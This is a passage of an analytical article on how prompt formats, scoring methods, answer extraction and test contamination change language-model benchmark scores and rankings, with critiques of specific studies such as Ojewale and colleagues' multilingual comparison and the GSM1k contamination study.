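| Model | Reference score | Lowest | Highest | Right under all 26 | Settings won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 88.0 | 30.6 | 88.6 | 3.7 | 16 |
| llama3.3-70b | 83.2 | 52.0 | 83.2 | 19.6 | 1 |
| qwen3-14b | 79.9 | 55.9 | 80.4 | 21.5 | 8 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 62.9 | 47.6 | 66.1 | 12.2 | 1 |

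Parupudi calls a correct answer robust only if the model gives it under all 26 settings. Like the all-snapshots rule in MATH(), this requirement automatically lowers the share of answers that count as robust. A model with an independent 95% chance of success under each setting would get only 26% of questions right under all of them. The requirement also explains much of why models got, on average, 85% of the questions they had answered correctly in the reference setting wrong in at least one other setting.

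The same definition weakens the claim that the order of neighbouring models depends on fragile answers. Parupudi compared neighbours on the questions that each of them got either always right or always wrong, and found them practically tied in all 11 pairs. But a question in this set separates two models only if one is right in all 26 settings and the other is wrong in all 26. Hardly any questions meet this condition, even when one model is clearly better. Mixtral-8x7b scored 8.2 points higher than llama3.2-3b in the reference setting and never scored lower in the other 25, yet they are also tied by this test.

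The number of winners also needs a closer look. The next table groups the settings by prompt format.

| End of the prompt | Labels | Settings | Winner | Winning score | Lead, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer with the letter only:" | A. | 6 | gemma4-31b in all six | 87–89% | 158–206 |
| "The correct option is" | (A) | 6 | gemma4-31b in all six | 81–82% | 187–240 |
| "Answer (1-4):" | 1. | 6 | qwen3-14b in all six | 60–63% | 91–292 |
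| "Your choice:" | A) | 6 | gemma4-31b in four, qwen3-14b in two | 74–75% | 7–27 |
| "Answer:", cloze likelihood | None | 2 | llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b, one each | 61% | 1 and 3 |

A lead must be roughly 50 to 80 of the 3,679 questions to be statistically significant, depending on the scores and on how strongly the two models' results correlate. The eight settings in the last two rows are therefore ties at the top. In the other 18, gemma4-31b clearly wins with letters and qwen3-14b with digits. The choice of harness changes the winner, but only two of the four models that rank first in some setting do so by a significant margin.

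The two likelihood settings account for both of the extra winners, and very probably for gemma4-31b's lowest score. It came ninth and tenth in those settings, but with the options in their original order it got at least 41% right in every written format. Its written answers alone still cover most of its 58-point range, at least 36 points, because in one of the digit settings it scored no higher than the second-best model, which got 52.5%.

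Most of the changes in order also remain without the two likelihood settings. Kendall's tau between the reference ranking and the other 25 rankings averages 0.42, and the lowest value is −0.09. Even if both likelihood settings had that lowest value, the average for the remaining 23 would be at most about 0.47.

The drop with digits may still be partly due to answers the harness couldn't read. Only the first prompt in the table includes an instruction to write just the label. After "Answer (1-4):", a model that begins with an explanation can use up its eight tokens before it reaches a digit, and the harness then counts the answer as wrong. Parupudi recorded how many answers the harness couldn't read but left separating them from wrong answers to future work, so it is unclear whether gemma4-31b chose worse answers with digits or simply didn't reach a digit in time. The harness can also misread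 letters. It converts the text to capitals before searching for a letter from A to D, so the word "a" can count as answer A.

The order of the options had less effect than the format. In the reference format, gemma4-31b scored between 87.3% and 88.6% in all six orders. The position of the correct option still mattered for the smallest model, llama3.2-3b. Because of how Parupudi assembled the TruthfulQA questions, the correct option was always first in the reference setting, and llama3.2-3b scored 19 points higher on these questions in that setting than when the correct option was last. Most of the other models did slightly worse when the correct option was first. Without TruthfulQA, the number of winners falls from four to three.

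The 12 models averaged 75% in the reference setting. On average, they answered 60% of all questions correctly in all six orders, 40% in all four written formats, and 31% in the reference setting and both likelihood settings. Parupudi concludes that the scoring method matters most. But the likelihood settings also hide the options, so without hybrid scoring, this comparison can't separate the effect of changing the scoring from the effect of changing the task.

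Shortening a benchmark can make it more sensitive to the harness. Answers to the 100 questions that best separated strong from weak models changed between right and wrong for 96% of the models, compared with 85% for all questions. Across the 26 settings, the full benchmark produced four different winners, a random selection of 100 questions produced 5.1 on average, and the 100 most discriminating questions produced 5.7, so most of the increase comes from the smaller sample.

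### The character between the examples

Su and colleagues changed even less in their study of separators. They kept the questions and solved examples the same and tried 30 different characters between the examples, including the usual line break. The table shows the best and worst MMLU scores.

| Model | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 (exclamation mark) | 64.2 (closing bracket) |
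| GPT-4o | 78.6 (at sign) | 33.0 (question mark) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 (exclamation mark) | 41.5 (hash) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 (exclamation mark) | 30.8 (question mark) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (ampersand) |

The claim that the right separator can put any model first can only apply to the three small models. Llama-3.1-70B's worst score is 12 points above Llama-3.1-8B's best, so no separator could reverse their order. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, the gap between best and worst scores was only 1.8 to 10.5 points for the four open-weight models.

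The choice of separator changes the model's input, so it may make the answers themselves worse. In a simple lookup task, Llama-3.1-8B gave the relevant entry 25% more attention when line breaks separated the examples than when spaces did. Telling the model which separator to expect raised Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU score over all the separators from 49.7% to 63.9%, though Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3 points.

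Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. They gave seven models 12 prompt templates per benchmark and scored the results both with the usual automatic method, which for multiple-choice questions meant likelihood scoring, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response. They measured how well the rankings from different templates agreed using Spearman's rank correlation, which is based on how many places each model moves.

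| Benchmark | Models | Usual method | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Gemma-2-9B's score on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template when likelihood scoring was used, but its standard deviation was only half a point with the judge. A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, the usual method was a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's.

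In the multiple-choice comparison, though, the judge read answers that the models had written, while likelihood scoring used only probabilities. The gain in stability may therefore come partly from letting the models write, not only from using a judge. When people checked a sample of the written answers, 27% of the questions were still answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. These changes can largely cancel out in a model's average score.

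### Taking the options away

Reading a model's choice more carefully won't help if the options reveal the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested how much the options reveal by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct one without seeing the question. They trained it on one part of each benchmark and tested it on another.

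| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has ten options per question. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong options, which may have made them easier to recognise as wrong. In one biology question, for example, the correct option is much longer than the others.

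These results show what a model can learn from the options, but an ordinary model may use less than that. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that also sees the question may ignore such clues.

One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen slowly double in volume at a constant temperature. The gas gains about 2.9 J/K and its surroundings lose the same amount, so the total is 0. Gemma-3-27B calculated only the gas's change. Without options, it answered 2.89 J/K. With ten options, it made the same mistake and picked the nearest value, 3.2 J/K. The model that was given only the options answered correctly. The correct option, "0", was the only one without a unit.

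Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching instead. The tested model gets only the question and writes an answer. A second model, the matcher, checks whether the answer agrees with the reference. The answer can use different wording and add detail, but it must contain everything in the reference, and numbers must be within 1%. The matcher doesn't have to be able to solve the problem.

To compare grading methods, the team used Scott's pi, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance. If two methods give the same verdict on a share *P*_o of the answers and mark an average share *m* as correct, then

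pi = (*P*_o − *P*_e) / (1 − *P*_e), where *P*_e = *m*² + (1 − *m*)²

If two graders each mark 70% of the answers as correct and agree on 80% of all answers, chance alone would produce 58% agreement, so pi is (0.80 − 0.58)/0.42, or 0.52.

The first test used Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest MATH problems. A program that compares mathematical expressions provided the true verdicts.

| Method | Scott's pi |
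|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as a judge without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze likelihood | 0.07 |

The agreement value for multiple choice is low mainly because the model picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve without seeing the options, which accounted for 85% of the disagreements. But the comparison favours matching, because the matcher graded the same written answer as the program, while the multiple-choice result came from a separate attempt. Even a second free-form answer to each problem wouldn't have agreed perfectly with the first.

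Two of the researchers graded about 800 answers by hand for each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (a set of 198 difficult science questions). The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Judges without a reference answer accepted too many wrong answers, and these made up over 80% of the strongest judges' errors.

The ranking of 17 models also changed. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when they had to answer freely. R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Gemma-3-27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell considerably on GPQA Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the first three rose because developers typically optimise such models for chat, but they didn't test this. Changing the matcher made no significant difference to the ranking.

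Many multiple-choice questions don't make sense without their options, so they can't be used to test free answers. After the researchers removed questions that were too vague or had several right answers, 493 of the MMLU-Pro questions they had graded and 126 from GPQA Diamond remained. Science and mathematics make up a larger share of the remaining questions than before, and law and history a smaller share. On GPQA Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points without the options, and the best model reached 60%. With 126 questions and scores near that level, a lead must be about 9 to 12 points to be significant, so small changes in the ranking mean little.

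### Reasoning that nobody asked for

Models also differ in how they respond to a request for the answer alone. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared three conditions:

- The prompt asked the model to reason step by step.
- The prompt asked for only the final answer, without any working (the requested answer).
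- The researchers wrote the beginning of the answer for the model and stopped it after at most 16 more tokens (the forced answer).

The 29 open-weight models in the main experiment often ignored the second request. On average, 43% of their requested answers on GSM8K were longer than 16 tokens, and individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. In a sample of these long answers, 63% contained a reasoning step. The extra writing improved accuracy on MATH, where 38.0% of the long requested answers were right, compared with 17.7% of forced answers and 46.9% of step-by-step answers to the same questions.

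The study ranks models by their gain from step-by-step reasoning (their score with it minus their score without it), not by their accuracy. Forcing answers instead of requesting them reversed the order of 20% of model pairs on GSM8K and 21% on MATH. Changing only the prompt template reversed 4–8%.

The effect on accuracy can still be large. Qwen4-Max, the strongest model in the study, gained 2.7 points from step-by-step reasoning over its requested answers and 16.0 over its forced ones, so its requested answers were 13.3 points more accurate than its forced ones. A model that obeys the request gets no such advantage, so a harness without a length limit can rank it below a model it would beat if both had to answer at once.

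The effect of solved examples also depends on the way of answering. On GSM8K, five examples that showed only final answers cut the share of requested answers that were long from about 44% to 4%. The models' average score fell by 5.7 points because they had mostly stopped reasoning. With forced answers, which left no room to reason, the same examples raised the average score by 2.9 points.

### A different skill or a different reading

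A format change affects only how an answer is read if the harness can apply it without changing the prompt or how much the model can write. For example, a new program for finding letters, a judge, or a matcher can run on saved answers. Lettered and hybrid likelihood also meet this test, since they use the same prompt and differ only in which probabilities the harness compares. If the ranking changes in these cases, at least one of the methods is misreading some models' answers.

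Two of the changes alter the skill being tested. When the options are hidden, a model has to produce the right answer rather than recognise it, and it can reason in writing only if it has room for working. Different rankings can therefore both be correct, and the better one to use is the one that matches how people will use the model. Cloze scoring removes both the options and the room for working, and also reads the answer from probabilities, so if two models swap places between cloze scoring and written answers, the swap doesn't show which change caused it.

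Labels, separators and the order of the options can change a model's answer without changing the knowledge or reasoning that the question requires. If they affect a ranking, that ranking partly measures how well each model performs with a particular layout. Averaging scores over several layouts reduces this effect, but averaging scores from answers with and without written reasoning would mix two different abilities.

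## A direct comparison in six languages

Ojewale and colleagues compared three static benchmarks with two functional ones in English, French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Yoruba. They reported that arithmetic scores fell by up to 24% on the functional test and that "model rankings change significantly". Their tables contradict the first claim and only weakly support the second.

The main comparison covers six open-weight models that are now old: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-it, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, and Cohere's Aya-23-35B and Aya-Expanse-32B. Only one of the skills has both a static and a functional test.

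| Skill | Static test | Functional test |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic | M-GSM, 250 questions (English, French, Spanish) | CL-GSM Symbolic, 500 questions drawn from 100 templates |
| Reading comprehension | Belebele, 900 questions | – |
| Knowledge | M-MMLU, a translated MMLU (no Yoruba) | – |
| Following instructions | – | CL-IFEval, a translated IFEval |

### Translating the templates

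The team translated the GSM-Symbolic templates and IFEval prompts with Google Translate. At least two native speakers per language, most of them students at a US university, then compared the translations with the English. For Yoruba, which makes up 0.0009% of the web pages in the Common Crawl archive, the team also recruited a speaker in Nigeria. The reviewers checked that each instruction kept its meaning and strictness and corrected mistakes before anyone filled the templates with values.

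They left some overly literal wording that didn't affect the answers. In the Spanish version of the toy question, for example, Emma "observa" her cousin, which means she looks at him rather than looks after him.

The French version of the die question still has a more serious problem. It asks for the probability of rolling a number above 2 "plutôt que" (rather than) two odd numbers in a row. The reference answer is 25, the difference between 50% and 25%, but the French wording doesn't ask for a difference. The English wording, "how much more likely", is also ambiguous, which is why Enevoldsen and colleagues rewrote it for their own benchmark. Ojewale's team found that this template had the lowest accuracy across models and languages and attributed this to weak probabilistic reasoning, but the unclear wording is at least as plausible a cause.

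The reviewers also flagged IFEval prompts that make no sense in some scripts. Arabic and Hindi have no capital letters, so a response in either language can't be "all in capitals". The team removed such prompts from every language, which reduced the set from 541 prompts to 371.

The published scores, however, almost certainly come from all 541 prompts. All 36 scores in the main CL-IFEval table match a whole number of successes out of 541. For example, Aya-23's English score of 46.21% is 250 out of 541. No whole number of successes out of 371 would give that score, since 171 gives 46.09% and 172 gives 46.36%. Including the other 170 prompts matters most for Arabic and Hindi. If the models failed all 170 in Arabic, their average on the remaining 371 would be 53% instead of the published 37%.

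### The missing drop in arithmetic

M-GSM and CL-GSM Symbolic both test grade-school arithmetic, so a lower score on the second could mean that the first overstates ability. In their abstract, Ojewale and colleagues report drops of 24% in English, 17% in French and 18% in Spanish. The table below shows the scores in percent, with M-GSM before the arrow and CL-GSM Symbolic after it.

| Model | English | French | Spanish |
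|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.0 → 86.8 | 73.6 → 78.2 | 85.2 → 81.8 |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 85.6 → 82.6 | 76.0 → 76.4 | 84.0 → 82.2 |
| Aya-23-35B | 66.8 → 56.0 | 58.8 → 55.0 | 60.0 → 59.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 66.4 → 77.0 | 37.2 → 49.6 | 51.2 → 54.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 63.2 → 56.8 | 51.2 → 55.0 | 53.6 → 62.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8 → 48.6 | 44.4 → 39.4 | 36.8 → 34.6 |
| **Average** | **69.1 → 68.0** | **56.9 → 58.9** | **61.8 → 62.5** |

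The average falls by 1.2 points in English and rises slightly in French and Spanish. No way of averaging these scores could produce the drops reported in the abstract, because no model lost that much. The largest relative losses are 16% in English (Aya-23), 11% in French and 6% in Spanish (both Mistral).

The abstract also gives a drop of 15–24% from Belebele to CL-IFEval, depending on the language, and a drop of 0.5–3% from M-MMLU to CL-IFEval. None of CL-IFEval's four accuracy measures reproduces either range.

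Ojewale and colleagues don't explain the mismatch in the revised paper, and they kept the same figures in the abstract of the version published at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. The most likely explanation is that they updated some parts of the paper and not others. For instance, the difference between Aya-Expanse's best and worst CL-IFEval scores across English, French and Spanish is 25.88 points in the text but 23.47 in the table. An appendix still lists CL-IFEval with 541 prompts.

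### Gemma's suspiciously low static score

Gemma-2 scored 10.6 points higher in English and 12.4 points higher in French on the functional test than on the static one. On average, the other five models scored 3.5 points lower in English and about the same in French and Spanish.

Gemma-2's functional score in English looks normal. At 77.0%, it is close to the 79.1% that Mirzadeh and colleagues measured on the original GSM-Symbolic. Its static score is oddly low. M-GSM consists of GSM8K questions, and Gemma-2 solved only 66.4% of the English ones, compared with 87% of the 100 original GSM8K questions that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested. That difference is more than four standard errors, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it.

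GPT-4o-mini's results are even stranger. It scored 95% on the same 100 GSM8K questions but 65.6% on M-GSM in English and 43.2% in Spanish. Something in the M-GSM set-up must have lowered both models' scores.

The most likely cause is strict answer extraction. Ojewale's team scored M-GSM by "strict match", a rule that typically accepts a number only after a set phrase such as "The answer is". Under such a rule, a model that calculates correctly but ends with "So she makes $18" gets no credit. The UK AI Security Institute's separate implementation of the benchmark, *MGSM*, requires only the final number to match. Ojewale's team did not specify the extraction rule for CL-GSM Symbolic, so that test and M-GSM may have treated the same kind of answer differently.

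Another possible explanation is a technical fault that once affected Gemma-2 on a public leaderboard. According to *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the leaderboard's harness most likely left out a special token that Gemma-2 needs at the start of its input. That harness was a modified copy of the one Ojewale's team used. But a missing token would probably have lowered Gemma's functional score too, and it couldn't explain GPT-4o-mini's result.

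Extracting the answers again from the saved outputs with a more lenient rule would settle the question. If Gemma's true English M-GSM score were 87%, Gemma would lead Aya-23 on both tests, and the clearest reversal in the arithmetic results would disappear. The average English drop would grow to 4.6 points, in line with the GSM-Symbolic experiments, although the original rule may have missed other models' correct answers too.

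Even with identical scoring, the two arithmetic tests use different questions and solved examples, so it would be better to vary the M-GSM questions themselves. According to Kosei Uemura's researcher page at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, the MGSM-Pro dataset does this with five versions of each question. In tests across nine languages, scores dropped sharply in many of the languages with little training data when the numbers in the questions were changed. A model that handled the changes well in a widely used language didn't necessarily do so in the others.

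### Comparing reading with following instructions

Belebele and CL-IFEval test no such common skill. In one CL-IFEval prompt, the model has to write a riddle about the name Sheldon in exactly ten words, all in capitals. Qwen3-8B answered "SHELDON, A NAME WITH A FUNKY RING," which is all in capitals but only seven words long, so it failed the prompt. This failure has no bearing on whether Qwen3-8B's 92.6% on Belebele overstates how well it reads.

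The size of the gap also depends on how CL-IFEval is scored. In the table, the six models' English scores average 87.7% on Belebele and 69.1% on M-MMLU.

| CL-IFEval measure | Average score | Belebele minus CL-IFEval | M-MMLU minus CL-IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level strict | 60.1 | 27.6 | 9.0 |
| Prompt-level loose | 66.4 | 21.2 | 2.6 |
| Instruction-level strict | 69.4 | 18.2 | −0.3 |
| Instruction-level loose | 75.1 | 12.5 | −6.0 |

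There is no reason why a knowledge test and an instruction-following test should produce the same percentage, so the gap between them does not measure inflation. If it did, M-MMLU would overstate ability by 9 points in the first row and understate it by 6 in the last.

Guessing, which earns about 25% on Belebele but almost nothing on CL-IFEval, distorts the comparison further. A common correction rescales the score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 100:

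corrected score = (score − 25) / 75

In Yoruba, the six models average 31.5% on Belebele and 13.4% on CL-IFEval under prompt-level strict scoring, an apparent drop of 18 points. However, the corrected Belebele score is 8.6%, almost 5 points below the CL-IFEval score.

The same problem affects the study's finding that functional tests reveal larger differences between languages. For each model, Ojewale and colleagues subtracted the lowest score among English, French and Spanish from the highest. Averaged over the six models, the difference is 5.2 points on M-MMLU, 6.4 on Belebele and 19.5 on CL-IFEval. In arithmetic, however, the difference is smaller on the functional test (11.3 points) than on the static one (13.5). The larger differences are therefore specific to CL-IFEval. They may reflect a real weakness in following French and Spanish instructions, but translation errors and checks designed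 for English could also produce them.

### Which models change places

Ojewale and colleagues give two examples to support their claim about rankings. In the first, they say that Aya-23 beats Gemma-2 on M-GSM, the static test, but does consistently worse on CL-GSM Symbolic, the functional one, in the same languages. Their table shows this reversal only in English, where Aya-23 leads by a single question on M-GSM. In French and Spanish, Aya-23 leads on both tests, and its lead on CL-GSM Symbolic is 5.4 points in French and 4.6 in Spanish.

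In the second example, Aya-23 outranks Aya-Expanse and Qwen3 on Belebele in Yoruba but not on CL-IFEval. On Belebele, the three models score 31.4%, 29.4% and 29.7% respectively, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. Aya-23's leads of about 2 points could be due to chance, since they are smaller than the standard error of the difference, 2.2 points. On CL-IFEval, it trails the other two by four and six prompts out of 541, which could also be due to chance.

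A count of all the reversed pairs gives a fuller picture. The last row compares two static tests with each other.

| Pairs reversed, out of 15 | English | French | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-GSM and CL-GSM Symbolic | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| Belebele and CL-IFEval | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| M-MMLU and CL-IFEval | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Belebele and M-MMLU | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

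In English, Kendall's tau is 0.73 between the two arithmetic tests and 0.47 between Belebele and CL-IFEval. Tests of different skills rank these models differently whether or not one of the tests is functional. Over the five languages, Belebele and CL-IFEval rank 14 pairs of models differently, while Belebele and M-MMLU, which are both static, rank 13 pairs differently. The lower tau is therefore not by itself evidence that functional testing changes the ranking.

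Models also change places only with their neighbours in the ranking. In all five languages, Qwen3, Gemma-2 and Aya-Expanse take the first three places on Belebele, M-MMLU and CL-IFEval, ahead of the other three models. The gap between the two groups does change. Third and fourth place are 4 points apart on Belebele in English and 23 points apart on CL-IFEval, partly because Belebele scores near 90% leave little room for differences.

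Most of the individual reversals are weak as well. These are the four between Belebele and CL-IFEval in English, under prompt-level strict scoring:

| Pair | Lead on Belebele | Lead on CL-IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 and Qwen3 | Gemma-2 by 0.8 | Qwen3 by 12.0 |
| Gemma-2 and Aya-Expanse | Gemma-2 by 3.4 | Aya-Expanse by 0.4 |
| Aya-23 and Mistral | Aya-23 by 6.1 | Mistral by 0.2 |
| Mixtral and Mistral | Mixtral by 5.8 | Mistral by 0.6 |

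In each pair, chance could explain one of the two leads. In four of the six reversals between the arithmetic tests, the static lead is at most 6.4 points and the functional lead is at most 2.6, and chance could explain both. The other two reversals, between Gemma-2 and Aya-23 in English and between Gemma-2 and Mistral in French, both involve Gemma-2's doubtful M-GSM scores.

Loose scoring makes one of the weak reversals convincing. Mistral's English score on CL-IFEval rises from 46.4% to 57.1% at the prompt level, and Aya-23's from 46.2% to only 49.2%. Mistral then leads by 8 points, with a standard error of 3, although it clearly trails Aya-23 on Belebele. The same happens in French. Mistral seems to have followed many instructions correctly but added an opening line or formatting that strict scoring rejects.

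This reversal is useful to someone who needs a model that follows instructions about form, because they would have chosen the wrong one of the two by their Belebele scores. The reversal is not evidence that Aya-23's reading score is too high. Only a reading test with new passages and the same format as Belebele could show that.

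## Why a static score can overstate ability

Researchers have tested models on new questions written in the same format as GSM8K. Some models did markedly worse on the new questions than on the originals, while others did just as well. A static score can be too high for three reasons. The model may have seen the test questions in training, its developer may have trained it heavily on that type of task, or the developer may have tested many versions and published the one that scored highest partly by luck. Any of these can also change the ranking if it affects some models more than others.

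### New questions in the style of GSM8K

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with the same number of steps. A second person then solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. The team then removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, because larger numbers make the arithmetic harder. They kept the set private to keep it out of training data.

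People found GSM1k and GSM8K about equally hard. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. Others were asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, and they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

The table shows five of the largest drops and five models with small drops or none. Scores are in percent.

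| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Command | 44.7 | 38.3 | 6.5 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | −3.8 |

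Across all 63 models, the average drop was 2.1 points. Seventeen models scored significantly lower on GSM1k and two significantly higher, while chance alone would produce about three significant differences in total. Even the models with large drops solved many problems they had never seen, including Phi-2, which got half of them right.

The ranking changed only moderately on GSM1k. Among the 28 models that scored above 70% on GSM8K, 31 of the 375 untied pairs reversed order, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.83. Eight of these reversals involved Math-Shepherd, a small model trained specifically for mathematics, which fell from 12th place to 20th. GSM8K did hide a clear difference between Math-Shepherd and Llama-3-70B. Math-Shepherd led by 0.9 points on GSM8K but trailed by 5.2 points, about three standard errors, on GSM1k.

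Some of the drops on GSM1k match those on GSM-Symbolic. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points when Długosz and colleagues reran GSM-Symbolic, and GPT-4o lost almost nothing on either test. Phi-2 lost 20 points on the GSM-Symbolic variants, but that drop vanished when code did the arithmetic. It also lost 6.3 points on GSM1k, where the answers are no larger than in GSM8K, so difficulty with large numbers is probably not its only problem.

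### Why strong models may show no drop

A memorised answer raises a model's score only on a question that the model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a share *c*, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Then

static score = *a* + *c*(1 − *a*)

and the score is too high by *c*(1 − *a*). A model that can solve 60% of the questions and has memorised 30% of the answers will score 72%, ahead of an uncontaminated model that can solve 70%. For a model that can solve 95%, the same amount of memorisation adds only 1.5 points.

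Zhang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the leading models showed no drop. Either these models reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones, or their developers were more careful to keep test questions out of the training data. The team leans towards the first reason because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

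The formula supports this reading. If memorised answers explain the whole 6.2-point drop of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *c* is 20%. The same *c* would produce a drop of only 2.0 points for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose measured drop was 1.4 points, with a standard error of 1.2. A strong model's score can therefore be nearly right even if its training data contained the test.

### Signs of memorisation

Searching the training data would be the most direct way to find contamination. But Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that outsiders have no access to the training data. Researchers therefore look for signs of memorisation in the models themselves.

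Models usually assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so a high probability for a test's text is one sign that the test was in the training data. The GSM1k team compared the average log-probability per character that each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions with the model's drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k. The rank correlation was 0.36 (p = 0.03), so models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K tended to have larger drops. The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would mean a stronger link, but the main text gives it as the correlation itself.

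There are striking exceptions to this pattern:

- Mixtral-8x22B assigned the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version the highest, yet their drops were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points.
- Math-Shepherd assigned a fairly low probability but had the second-largest drop. Its training used a second model that scored the individual steps of solutions, which may have passed on information about the right solutions.
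- The Llemma models assigned a high probability and had a few GSM8K problems in their public training data, but showed hardly any drop.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably only part of the explanation. They suggest that some developers collected training problems that resemble GSM8K, or picked the model version that scored best on the benchmark.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used a more direct test, giving models the beginning of a problem and checking whether the models could supply the rest. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-7B continued "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

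The table shows how often two models completed a problem word for word after seeing the first 60% of it. AIME is a yearly American mathematics competition.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Mathematical skill alone can't explain these completions, because the missing words often contain arbitrary details. Qwen could complete problems only from tests that were public before its release, which is strong evidence that its training data included them. When given 60% of each problem's text, it also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.0% of those in LiveMathBench.

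The experiment doesn't measure how many points this memorisation adds, because Qwen may be able to solve many of the memorised problems anyway. Qwen's lead over Llama may still be real. Wu's team found that Qwen also outperformed Llama on the newer tests, and they regard it as the stronger model in mathematics.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that earn high rewards. Random rewards noticeably improved its MATH-500 score, although they carried no information about which answers were right. Part of the gain came from learning the expected answer format. Wu and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to memorised answers that the training made easier to retrieve.

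To check this, they generated arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, which no model could have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these. The contrast fits their explanation, but long calculations with decimals are also a very different task from competition problems. Variants of the MATH-500 problems would have been a better comparison.

### Paraphrased database questions

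Paraphrasing a question tests whether a model depends on the exact wording. In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied this test to four benchmarks in which a model turns a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. GPT-5 wrote ten paraphrases of each question, and a program ranked them by how much their grammatical structure differed from the original. The team removed paraphrases that strayed too far in meaning, gave the rest to six models and ran the queries the models wrote.

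They then calculated Kendall's tau between the rank of the paraphrase and the change in accuracy. A value of −1 means accuracy fell at every step away from the original wording, and 0 means there was no trend.

| Benchmark | Released | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 |

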